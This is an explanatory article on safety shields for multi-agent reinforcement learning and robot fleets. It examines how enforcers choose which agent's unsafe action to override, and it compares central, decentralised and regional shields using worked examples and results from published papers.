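# Which agent gets overridden when a joint action is unsafe

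## When every action is safe alone but the combination is not

Autonomous machines increasingly share roads, warehouse floors, airspace and power lines. Researchers call each machine, or the program that controls it, an agent. Whether one agent's action is safe often depends on what the others do at the same moment, so a group can cause an accident even if each agent would pass a safety check on its own. Engineers therefore add a mechanism that monitors the group and changes an agent's action when the combination is dangerous. Choosing whose action to change is a separate decision from whether to intervene, and there are several competing rules for making it.

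The smallest case has two vehicles, A and B, on course to meet at a crossing. Each can choose Go or Wait.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | collision | safe |
| A waits | safe | safe |

Each cell of the table is a joint action, the combination of actions that all agents choose at one moment. Three of the four are safe. The safety rule excludes only Go with Go, so either vehicle may go if the other waits. The rule does not identify either vehicle as the one at fault. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) opens with a case that has the same structure. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes safety among several agents as "an emergent property" of the way the agents are coupled.

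The point holds beyond traffic. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves formally that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The counterexample is deliberately tiny, but it means that certifying each agent separately is not enough to certify the system. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach the same conclusion for AI agents that write and run their own programs.

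Suppose now that going is each vehicle's intended action, meaning the action an agent would take or request if it were not corrected. Control engineering papers call this the "nominal" action. An enforcer is a mechanism, either central or on board each agent, that changes actions so that a safety rule holds. Replacing an agent's intended action with another is called a correction, or override. At the crossing, the enforcer can prevent the collision by making A wait, making B wait, or making both wait, and the safety rule gives no reason to prefer one of these options.

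### Corrections that can be divided

At the crossing, one agent loses a whole turn, but in other conflicts the enforcer can spread the loss. Suppose three agents want 20, 40 and 60 units of power from a line that carries 100. Each request is safe alone, and so is any pair, since the two largest total exactly 100. All three together total 120. The safety deficit, the amount by which the intended actions together fall short of the safety constraint, is therefore 20 units, and the enforcer has to cut that much from the requests.

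| Correction | Wants 20 | Wants 40 | Wants 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Take 20 from the smallest user | 0 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Take 20 from the middle user | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Take 20 from the largest user | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Take the same amount from each | 13⅓ | 33⅓ | 53⅓ | 100 |
| Take a sixth from each | 16⅔ | 33⅓ | 50 | 100 |

Every corrected row loads the line with 100 units, so all are equally safe. Infinitely many other corrections would work too, since the cuts only need to add up to 20. But they affect the agents very differently. The first correction leaves the smallest user with nothing, while taking the same 20 units from the largest user would remove a third of its request. Even cutting the same amount from each user is uneven in proportion, since it takes a third of the smallest user's request and a ninth of the largest user's.

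The three agents are tied only under the rule as written. If one of them runs a hospital ventilator, cutting it off is itself a harm, and a good rule would include that. Once the designers have put everything they regard as safety into the rule, they need another criterion to break any remaining ties. Bharadwaj, Bloem and Dimitrova (2019) conclude in *Synthesis of minimum-cost shields for multi-agent systems* that an enforcer needs a quantitative objective on top of the safety specification, because it can interfere with the agents in different ways.

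### How an enforcer works

An enforcer needs a safety rule and a model of what follows from each joint action. It can then let the agents choose, check their joint action, and replace an action if the check fails, or it can give each agent a list of permitted actions beforehand. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe both versions for a single agent that learns by trial and error from rewards. They call correction after the choice "post-posed" and restriction before it "preemptive".

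For one agent, the difference between overwriting an unsafe action and restricting its choices beforehand is mostly practical. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that overwriting is easier to add to an existing system, whereas a list of safe actions lets the agent choose the best of them. With several agents, the timing also affects which one has to give way. An enforcer that acts after the vehicles choose can leave them alone unless both try to go. One that acts beforehand may have to make B wait before anyone knows whether A wants to cross. Restricting choices early therefore still requires deciding whom to correct, but with less information.

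A shield is an enforcer computed from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) developed the idea for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs, before it was applied to learning agents. A shield has to intervene early, because blocking the last step before an accident is often too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal is visible. Their worked example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. The inflow can reach 2 litres a second, and the valve, once open, has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case 6 more litres arrive, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93.

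To compute such a limit, the algorithm that Könighofer and colleagues describe starts with the set of unsafe states and works backwards. It repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, whatever the agent does, until there are none left to add. In these added "dangerous" states, no harm has happened yet, but the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding it. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent out of both the unsafe and the dangerous states. A method that needs less computation tests one state at a time while the system runs, by simulating an emergency manoeuvre such as hard braking from the state that would come next. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an order to halt prevents a collision only if enough distance remains.

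At the crossing, looking ahead lets the enforcer prevent the collision and choose which vehicle to hold back, a choice it may lose if it delays. Suppose each vehicle needs 20 metres to stop. While both are 30 metres away, the enforcer can hold back either one. If A is 15 metres away and B is still at 30, only B can stop in time, so the enforcer has to hold back B. If both are at 15 metres, neither can stop in time, so the enforcer must never let the pair reach that point.

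These guarantees all depend on the model being accurate. Könighofer and colleagues note that if the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it, and that no shield can ensure a camera system has recognised an object correctly. Where certainty is impossible, designers can use a probabilistic shield, which blocks an action only if the risk of harm within a set number of steps exceeds a threshold.

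### Interfering as little as possible

Most enforcers are designed for minimal interference, meaning that they act only when they must and change as little as possible. *Shield Synthesis* calls for small violations to lead to only small deviations. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), which puts an enforcer on board each agent, requires that it modify behaviour only if necessary. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that this principle can conflict with safety, since the least intrusive enforcer never acts.

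The principle of minimal interference helps only a little in choosing between agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extend it to groups by having the enforcer change as few agents' actions as possible. At the crossing, this rules out making both vehicles wait but doesn't determine whether A or B should wait. On the power line, minimal interference sets the total cut at 20 units but doesn't determine how to divide it. *Towards Responsible AI* adds that the usual definition gives every intervention the same weight, although a minute's delay may matter far more for an ambulance than for a delivery van.

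In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield that acts after the agent has chosen replaces an unsafe action with a safe one that is "arbitrary but fixed". This is harmless with one agent, and they also offer a refinement in which the agent ranks its options and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. If someone used the arbitrary version at the crossing, the order in which a programmer happened to list the actions would become an unstated rule for whom to correct, and the same vehicle would give way every time.

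### Stopping everyone

Stopping all agents whenever any of them is at risk avoids having to choose which one to override, and is simple and, in theory, impartial. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) compares this approach with braking only the robots that need it, using simulated teams of three or four robots that had to reach goals among three or four obstacles. Both methods kept every robot safe in all 500 test runs, but selective braking got robots to their goals far more frequently, "often by an order of magnitude".

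The enforcer has to choose carefully which robots to override, because correcting one can endanger another. In an example from the same paper, the middle robot of three is about to hit an obstacle. The enforcer makes it brake, but then the robot on its right is about to run into it. So the enforcer checks again, brakes the right-hand robot too, and finds that the left-hand one can carry on. With four robots, such conflicts seem to have become common, and the selective enforcer's robots reached their goals much less often than robots without any enforcer, which were free to collide on the way.

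The same problem arises on a larger scale in warehouses. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) describes fleets of automated vehicles in which one fallen object or broken robot can trigger a halt of the whole system, which is more disruptive in a larger fleet. The paper proposes fencing off the affected area and letting the other vehicles continue or drive around it. However, any robot inside the fence when the alarm comes must still stay there, even if it is working properly, because the system can no longer confirm that it is safe.

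A stopped machine can also be unsafe. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Some paused to request a confirmation check first, and the requests piled up. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the delays added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. The company eventually ordered its fleet to pull over. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the cars had stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

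Having every agent wait is also a joint action, and an enforcer has to check it like any other. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, many in the middle of the road. The police blamed a malfunction, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), so no enforcer had chosen this stop, but it illustrates what a mass stop looks like on the road. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions passengers stranded for hours and videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars, but no reports of injuries.

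### Agents that nobody can correct

So far the enforcer could change any agent's action. But some agents are often outside its control, such as a human driver, a pedestrian or another company's machine. The agents it can control must then make all the changes needed to keep the joint action safe.

A shield handles such an agent by treating it as part of the environment, usually under worst-case assumptions. Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate this with two delivery drones. Their shield controls only one drone and assumes that the other is trying to collide with it. This guarantees safety however the second drone behaves, but the first drone must always give way. If B at the crossing has a human driver and A does not, an enforcer built this way will keep A waiting for as long as B might go, so B always has right of way because the enforcer cannot control it.

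If the largest user on the power line is beyond the enforcer's control and draws its 60 units, the other two must fit their combined request of 60 into the remaining 40. If the enforcer knows only that this user could draw up to 80, the other two must share 20 at all times, even when the large user takes almost nothing. If the large user could draw more than 100, no correction of the others is enough. Könighofer and colleagues note that one cannot compute a shield when no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement where possible.

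Some designs take the actions of the agent that can't be corrected as given and assign priority only among the machines. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes robots that work beside people and sometimes block one another. To break the deadlock, one robot gets priority and heads straight for its goal without avoiding the other robots, while they only keep out of the way. The robot with priority must still avoid humans.

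### What to ask of a rule

Any rule for choosing which agent to correct must keep the system safe, and whether it does depends as much on the model as on the rule. The chosen agent must also be physically able to comply. A vehicle cannot obey an order to wait if it is already too close to stop, and a user that draws 10 units cannot give up 20.

Among rules that pass both tests, it matters how much work still gets done, and the *MAMPS* experiment suggests that this can differ tenfold between equally safe rules. It also matters how the burden of correction is shared over time. Losing one turn at a crossing is trivial, but a rule that looks at one conflict at a time will not detect that the same agent has lost every turn for a year. Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026), in *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*, observe that existing methods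 often place a disproportionate burden on some agents, which over time can lead to inefficiency or strategic behaviour.

Agents, or the companies that build them, can learn how the enforcer chooses whom to override and adapt their behaviour to benefit. If the operator of the power line cuts all requests by the same fraction, everyone has a reason to ask for more than they need. If the enforcer at the crossing always holds back the vehicle that can still stop, a vehicle can get priority by arriving too fast to stop.

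## A central enforcer that changes as few agents as possible

A single enforcer with authority over all the agents can choose whom to override by changing as few of their actions as possible. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built such an enforcer, which they call a "centralized shield", for agents that learn by trial and error. It intervenes after the agents have chosen their actions but before they carry them out.

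Training alone had not kept the agents safe. With a higher penalty for colliding, agents using a basic learning algorithm still collided on some maps, and on two of the four they gave up on reaching their destinations.

### From a safety rule to a shield

The construction starts from a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule. The model lists the possible situations and how each joint action leads from one to the next. The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time, such as "two agents never occupy the same cell". An algorithm turns both into state diagrams and combines them. Each state of the combined diagram records the current situation and whether the agents have followed the rule so far.

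The algorithm then treats the diagram as a game between the environment and the agents, who act as a single player. In each round, the environment presents an observation, such as the distance between two agents, and the agents respond with a joint action. The agents lose if the game ever reaches a state that breaks the rule. The algorithm works backwards from those states, as for a single agent, to find the "winning region", which is the set of all states from which the agents can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

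The last step is to define the shield's output for each state and joint action. If the joint action leads to a state in the winning region, the shield leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the shield outputs a joint action that leads there and changes as few agents' actions as possible.

Treating the agents as one player makes this shield less restrictive than one that controls a single agent. A shield for one drone has to allow for anything the other drone might do, whereas a central shield controls both. At the crossing, it can leave all three safe joint actions available and block only Go with Go. Adalat and colleagues point out that a central shield can therefore preserve whichever safe joint action gives the team the highest reward.

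### Three ways to correct one move

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give an example with two agents, blue and orange, in a row of six cells. Blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. The safety rule excludes three of their nine joint actions: two in which one agent moves into the other's cell while the other stays, and one in which they try to swap places.

| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
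|---|---|---|---|
| Blue moves left | safe | safe | safe |
| Blue stays | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Blue moves right | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

Suppose blue intends to stay and orange intends to move left, which the paper writes as (stay, left). Orange would run into blue. The shield replaces the pair with (stay, stay), so that orange waits, and gives orange a small penalty to learn from.

The fewest-agents criterion doesn't single out this correction, even though it seems the obvious one. The shield could also send orange to the right, or let orange move left as it had chosen and push blue left into cell 2. Each of these changes exactly one agent's action. The last option overrides blue, which had only chosen to stay where it was.

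The criterion gives a stranger result if blue intends to move right and orange intends to move left. Stopping only one of them is not enough, since the other would still run into it. Stopping both is safe but changes two agents. The safe corrections that change only one agent make either blue or orange turn round and retreat in front of the other. Because the criterion counts how many agents are changed and ignores how much each one changes, a shield that follows it strictly has to choose one of these retreats, although many designers would prefer both agents to stand still.

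### When counting leaves a tie, and when it does not

The criterion does not determine which of the two vehicles at the crossing to override. On the power line, where the three requests exceed the capacity by 20 units, it allows the enforcer to take all 20 from any one user. But it rules out sharing the cut, since cutting every request by a sixth would change three agents instead of one.

The effect is clearer if the line's capacity falls while the three users still want 20, 40 and 60 units.

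| Line capacity | Safety deficit | Smallest group whose correction is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | any one user |
| 85 | 35 | the middle user or the largest |
| 70 | 50 | the largest user |
| 50 | 70 | the largest user and either of the others |

As the deficit grows, fewer sets of agents tie for the smallest number of changes, and the enforcer can no longer avoid overriding the largest user. This may be reasonable if the largest user is running a swimming pool heater, but the enforcer would also override the largest user if it were a hospital.

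Similarly, suppose a bus must turn across the paths of two cars that are not in each other's way, and all three want to go. The shield can resolve both conflicts by stopping the bus, but if it lets the bus go, it must stop both cars. To change as few agents as possible, the shield therefore stops the bus every time, however many passengers it carries. This criterion tends to override agents that are involved in several conflicts at once.

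If ties remain, the method of breaking them decides which agent is overridden. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues define the correction as a safe joint action with the fewest changes, but do not specify which one to use if there are several. In practice, the program may use whichever it finds first, which is as accidental as the "arbitrary but fixed" replacement in a single-agent shield. A developer who switched to a different solver could reverse which agent waits at a crossing without changing the safety rule.

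If A and B both try to go, the criterion allows a central shield to stop A, even when the team gains most from A going first. The shield will preserve the best joint action if A goes and B waits, but that does not help when both try to go.

### Putting a price on each correction

In 2019, Bharadwaj and colleagues had already proposed a more deliberate way to choose which agents to override, in which the shield minimises a cost function while enforcing a safety rule. They describe their work as the first to compute shields with such quantitative objectives.

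Könighofer, who co-wrote the paper, outlined the options for the cost function in a talk the same year, *Shield Synthesis for AI* (2019). The simplest function counts interferences, much like the fewest-agents criterion that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues later used. Another assigns different costs to interfering with different agents. If stopping A has a cost of 1 and stopping B has a cost of 3, the shield breaks the tie at the crossing by stopping A.

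But it will stop A whenever the two vehicles meet, so the researchers also developed fair shields, which must not keep interfering with the same agent. When stopping either vehicle costs 1, stopping A every time costs as much as alternating, so minimising the cost cannot protect A. When stopping A costs 1 and stopping the other vehicle costs 3, alternating costs 2 per conflict on average, twice as much as always stopping A, and the designer has to decide whether fairness is worth the difference.

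A fair shield also needs memory. To alternate at the crossing, it must record which vehicle waited last. If it has to record which of four agents it corrected last, each situation in its model can become four separate states. The designer must also decide what a fair rule should equalise, such as the number of corrections or the time lost.

Könighofer's talk also shows how to compute a shield that minimises a cost, using a single traffic-light controller as the example. The controller has learned to reduce total waiting time, and can do so by never giving a small farm road a green light. The shield has two costs at each step. One is for poor behaviour, such as the length of the longest queue. The other is for interference: 1 if the shield overrides the controller and 0 if it does not. A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines them:

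cost = λ × behaviour cost + (1 − λ) × interference cost

The algorithm then solves a "mean-payoff game", in which the aim is to minimize the average cost per step over an endless run. Suppose the longest queue would average 8 cars without the shield, and 6 if the shield overrode the controller at every step. With λ at 0.5, the cost per step is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 with constant overriding and 4 without any, so it is better to override. With λ at 0.2, the costs are 2 and 1.6, so it is better not to.

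*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) uses the same two kinds of cost but assumes that the environment follows known probabilities instead of acting as an opponent, so the shield minimises expected costs. This suits traffic, where a shield designed for the worst possible arrivals at every moment might interfere constantly.

Minimizing the average number of agents overridden over a long run can lead to different corrections from minimizing the number at each step. Suppose stopping one robot now will block a corridor and force the enforcer to stop four others later. Stopping two robots now may result in fewer overrides overall, but an enforcer using the fewest-agents criterion would still stop only one, because the criterion counts only the changes needed at the present step.

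Bharadwaj and colleagues demonstrated their shields in a simulation of drones planning missions in a warehouse, using ROS and Gazebo, two common tools for programming and simulating robots. A cost function makes the choice of which agent to correct explicit, so that others can examine and dispute it. But someone must still choose the function's values, deciding, for example, that interrupting a loaded drone is three times as bad as interrupting an empty one.

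### What the enforcer must know and command

A central shield does not need a detailed map. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images could be enough to build a shield for a team of search-and-rescue robots, which would learn the details of the terrain themselves. In the row of cells, the model can simply track the distance between the agents.

A coarse model can affect which agent the shield corrects. If the model leaves out the walls and tracks only the distance between the agents, the same state covers blue in cell 3, with room to retreat, and blue in cell 1, against the wall. To be safe in both cases, the shield cannot rely on pushing blue to the left, because that may fail. It must therefore correct orange whenever orange moves towards blue, even when blue has room to retreat.

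The demands are heavier while the system is running. At every step, the shield has to receive each agent's position and intended action before any of them moves, and send back its corrections in time. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that shields typically assume knowledge of all the agents and an ability to affect them instantaneously. Real networks have delays, so the shield would have to leave extra room for movement that has not yet been reported to it. A car travelling at 15 metres a second, for example, covers 3 metres during a delay of a fifth of a second.

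The enforcer also needs the authority to override every agent it treats as part of the team. That is plausible in a warehouse with one owner, but less so on a public road, where the vehicles belong to competing companies and private drivers. If a vehicle doesn't accept the enforcer's overrides, the other vehicles must work around it.

### How far central shields scale

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested their central shield on four grid maps, each with two agents trying to reach their targets. Without a shield, agents trained with CQ-learning, an algorithm that takes other agents into account only when it detects a conflict, still collided on every map in the final evaluation. With the shield, there were no collisions during or after training. The agents also took fewer steps on three of the maps. On the hardest, the average fell from about 43 steps to 28, although the best possible route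 took 18. On the fourth map, the average rose from about 11 to 12.

This is good evidence that the shield prevents collisions without ruining what the agents learn, but weaker evidence about which agent to correct. With only two agents, the fewest-agents criterion can do little except avoid changing both. The published table gives average steps, rewards and collisions, but not how often each agent was corrected.

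A central shield could not be computed for more than two agents on these maps, because the model must cover every combination of positions and every combination of actions. On a 5 by 5 grid with five possible moves for each agent, the numbers of these combinations grow as follows.

| Agents | Combinations of positions | Joint actions | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 125 |
| 2 | 625 | 25 | 15,625 |
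| 3 | 15,625 | 125 | about 2 million |
| 4 | 390,625 | 625 | about 244 million |
| 5 | about 9.8 million | 3,125 | about 31 billion |

Each additional agent multiplies the work by 125, and the factor is larger on a larger grid. A more complicated safety rule adds more states, because the shield has to track how far the agents have progressed towards breaking it.

*Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* uses the algorithm of Bharadwaj and colleagues for comparison, and reports that central shields became intractable beyond four agents on a 5 by 5 grid. Its estimates of the game's size are far higher than the figures above because its games also include the paths that agents plan to follow. Three agents on a 3 by 3 grid need about 10¹¹ states if they plan five steps ahead, and 10²⁰ if they plan ten. For 20 agents on a 50 by 50 grid, the smallest estimate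 is 10¹⁰⁴ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could build a game that large, so a method for large groups has to avoid building the whole game.

More recent methods can handle larger models, but the exponential growth remains. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reports that traditional methods often fail beyond 10,000 states. Its method computes shields for smaller subproblems and combines them, and it handled models about 100 times as large. The figures are not directly comparable with those for a fully visible grid, because the paper's setting, where an agent sees only part of its surroundings, is harder. But even a hundredfold gain is smaller than the increase from adding one agent in the table above.

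Other shortcuts give up part of the guarantee or rely on extra assumptions. Könighofer's talk lists several for probabilistic shields. The shield can look only a fixed number of steps ahead, or ignore agents that are too far away to matter. It can also compute the risk from each agent separately and combine the results, which assumes that the risks are independent. That assumption is questionable when agents react to one another, as two drivers do when both swerve into the same gap.

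Much of the research since 2021 has tried to avoid using a single shield for all agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues themselves divided the map among several smaller shields, which let them handle four agents. Adalat and colleagues describe later shields that merge when agents come close and split when they move apart. This saves a lot of computation when the agents are spread out, but if they all gather at one junction, the problem is as large as with a single shield.

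*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a further step: breaking a central shield into separate filters, one for each agent, so that agents can act without waiting for a central enforcer. But a method that starts from a finished central shield, such as the one by Melcer and colleagues that Adalat and colleagues discuss, still requires computing that shield first.

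## Limiting each agent's choices in advance

A central shield has to exchange messages with every agent at every step, and some agents have no reliable connection. Melcer (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, adds that even agents that normally communicate need a way to continue safely if radio interference or a hardware fault cuts them off. Engineers can provide this by giving each agent a permitted set, the actions it may choose from without communicating. They compute these sets beforehand for every situation the agents might meet. Nothing overrides an agent while it is running, but leaving Go out of its set amounts to overriding it in advance.

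### Every combination has to be safe

When agents choose independently, any permitted action of one can coincide with any permitted action of another, so the agents' sets of permitted actions are safe only if every combination of one action from each set is safe. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield that meets this condition "Cartesian", after the Cartesian product, which is the set of all such combinations.

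The safe joint actions at the crossing do not fit this pattern. They include one in which A goes and one in which B goes. To allow both joint actions, each agent's set must include Go, and then the two agents can go at once.

| A may choose | B may choose | Possible joint actions | All safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go or Wait | Go or Wait | 4 | no |
| Go or Wait | Wait | 2 | yes |
| Wait | Go or Wait | 2 | yes |
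| Wait | Wait | 1 | yes |

The most cautious approach permits an action only if it is safe against anything the other agent might do. Going is unsafe if the other vehicle also goes, so neither vehicle may go and both wait at an empty crossing. Adalat and colleagues use this case to show how such permissions can exclude the best safe behaviour. The two middle rows are better, but each favours one vehicle and permits only two of the three safe joint actions. The first row permits all three but also permits the collision.

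On the power line, the permitted sets are caps that add up to no more than 100 units, for example 20, 40 and 40. If the smallest user draws nothing one evening, its 20 units go unused because the largest user cannot know they are free. A central enforcer could let the largest user draw its full 60.

Some safety rules allow almost no independent choice. Melcer and colleagues mention a rule that an even number of agents must take a certain action. If one agent switches, the number becomes odd, so the agents must either communicate or settle on one joint action beforehand.

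Agents that cannot communicate must also keep their shields in the same state. A shield with memory moves to a new internal state after each joint action, and every agent must be able to work out that state from what it observes. Suppose each agent controls a valve and can see the water flowing through all the valves, but not whether the others are open. If water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve, an agent that sees no flow through another valve cannot tell whether it is open. Melcer and colleagues therefore accept only sets of actions that leave the next state "unambiguous".

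### The order of calculation as a hidden priority

Their algorithm starts from a finished central shield. For each situation, it picks one joint action that the shield allows, so each agent's permitted set has one action. These sets are safe but leave the agents no freedom. The algorithm then goes through the agents in turn and tries to add each agent's other actions to that agent's set. It accepts an action only if all the new combinations are safe and the next state stays unambiguous.

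At the crossing, suppose the algorithm starts from Wait with Wait and considers A first. Adding Go for A creates one new combination, A going while B waits, which is safe, so A now has both actions. Adding Go for B would create two new combinations, one of which is Go with Go, so B is limited to Wait. If the algorithm had considered B first, B would have gained Go and A would have been limited to Wait. The result also depends on the starting action.

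| Starting joint action | If the algorithm takes A first | If the algorithm takes B first |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | only A may go | only B may go |
| A goes, B waits | only A may go | only A may go |
| A waits, B goes | only B may go | only B may go |

Melcer and colleagues describe the starting action and the order as arbitrary, and acknowledge that the algorithm gives one agent "right of way". The other agent always keeps at least one safe action but has to accommodate whatever the favoured agent may do. Melcer compares this to a stop sign, where drivers can proceed safely because they know in advance how to tell who has priority. Drivers can look up that rule and argue about it, but the priority between A and B may come only from the order in which a program lists them.

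The agent without priority is restricted even when there is no conflict. Suppose each vehicle wants to go half the time, independently of the other. A central shield has to stop one of them only when both want to go, which is a quarter of the time. If only A may go, B's permitted set blocks it whenever it wants to go, which is half the time. Because the safety rule never requires A to move, B can stay blocked indefinitely while A remains parked.

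A comment in the published algorithm suggests shuffling the order of the agents at random. If the program shuffles once for each situation when it computes the shield, A may have priority at some crossings and B at others, but the same vehicle will always have priority at any particular crossing.

Other methods contain similar tie-breaks. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* uses the permitted sets that allow the most joint actions. At the crossing, letting only A go and letting only B go each allow two joint actions, so a fixed rule in the program has to choose between them. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network for each agent to score that agent's actions between 0 and 1, and permit actions that score above 0.5. When a joint action is unsafe, training mainly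 lowers the lowest score among the agents' actions. If A's network scores Go at 0.8 and B's scores it at 0.7 when the agents first collide, B will tend to lose permission to go. Which agent gets priority then depends on the random numbers used to start training.

### How much the agents lose

In the 2022 experiments, replacing the central shield with separate shields only slightly reduced the number of joint actions allowed. Two agents with five moves each have 25 joint actions. On average over all shield states, the central shield allowed 23.30 of them and the separate shields allowed 22.07. In a task where the agents had momentum and could not stop immediately, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81.

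These averages are reassuring about freedom of movement in general, but less so about conflicts, because in most states the agents are far apart and almost every joint action is safe. The separate shields are stricter when the agents are close, which is when it matters who gives way. At the crossing itself, they block one in three safe joint actions.

The agents' returns, the total rewards they collect, were mostly similar under both kinds of shield. The clearest loss was on the Pentagon map with random starting positions, where the average return fell from 88.4 to 80.3. In the momentum task, when agents could see positions but not speeds, those with separate shields did better, averaging 82.8 against 70.9 from fixed starting positions. No shielded agent broke the safety rule, while unshielded agents in the momentum task with random starts broke it about 116 times in 100 test runs. The returns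 are weak evidence of which agent gave way, because the main reward, 100 points each, came only when every agent had arrived.

Even for two agents on a grid, the raw central shield had 71,130 states, and adding momentum raised that to 170,348. Computing the grid shield took about five minutes, and splitting it up took less than 30 seconds. Melcer and colleagues also report that they wrote several versions of their environment models with "subtle but serious bugs" before getting them right.

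### When agents see different things

The 2022 method assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant facts. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) dropped this assumption in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*. They found that differences in what agents see can determine which one has to adapt. In their example, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the algorithm fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 cannot tell whether to match it or differ. The algorithm can instead fix agent 2's action and let agent 1 adjust.

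Suppose fog at the crossing prevents B from seeing whether A is there, but A can still see B. If B's permitted set includes Go, A must wait whenever B is at the line, because only A can see the other agent. The designers' only alternative is to forbid B to cross at all, even when the road is empty.

With many states, trying every way of fixing one agent and freeing another would take too long. Melcer and colleagues instead write the problem as a formula with yes-or-no variables and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. The formula requires every agent to have at least one permitted action for each possible observation. It also rules out unsafe combinations of actions in every state. If several solutions exist, the agents' priorities depend on which one the solver returns. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve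 every case, and this method sometimes fails to find a shield that exists.

A shield with memory can compensate for what agents cannot observe. *Generating Local Shields* gives the extreme case of two agents that observe nothing. A shield based only on current observations cannot determine when they should move, because every moment looks the same. But if a designer writes out a safe sequence of positions, a shield that counts the steps can guide both agents to their targets. The designer's sequence also determines which agent moves first.

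The paper also tested agents that moved at random within their permitted sets on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, two agents collided in 73% of runs and three in 97%. The least restrictive shield prevented every collision, but it sometimes found no action that was certain to be safe, which the paper counts as a shield failure.

| Agents | How far they see | Shield failures | All reach their targets |
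|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nothing | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 91% |
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 93% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 41% | 26% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 2% | 53% |

When the method fails, it doesn't identify which agent to correct, so a real system would need a fallback. With three agents and a view of one cell, the method failed more often than it succeeded.

### Shields that watch a region

Agents that can communicate locally need fewer of their choices fixed in advance. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map into regions and give each region its own shield, a design they call "factored shielding". To cross a border, an agent asks to leave one shield and join the next, and both shields must accept. If either refuses, the agent takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is.

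In a row of six cells, one shield monitors cells 1 to 3 and another monitors cells 4 to 6. Blue is in cell 3 and intends to stay, and orange is in cell 4 and wants to move left. Orange may leave its region, but the first shield blocks it from entering because cell 3 is occupied, so orange stays in cell 4. The agent already in the region keeps its place while the newcomer waits. A third agent that wants to move into cell 4 has to wait until orange has left, so one blocked move can hold up a queue.

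Waiting at borders slows the agents somewhat. With regions of 3 by 3 cells, two agents took 4% to 17% more steps than under a central shield, depending on the map. But the design can protect larger groups. Over 20,000 training runs, four shielded agents had no collisions in either of two layouts, while unshielded agents had about 207 in the first and 14,419 in the second. The unshielded agents earned higher rewards in the second layout.

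Some shields merge when agents meet, as in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A merged shield acts as a small central enforcer, so it needs its own rule for which agent to correct. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) that these shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead and so cannot guarantee safety indefinitely. For instance, a shield that looks three steps ahead may approve a speed from which a vehicle needs five steps to stop.

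### Promises made in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute a small shield for each agent instead of one central shield. Each shield is based only on what its agent can observe, and some agents can rely on guarantees about how others will behave.

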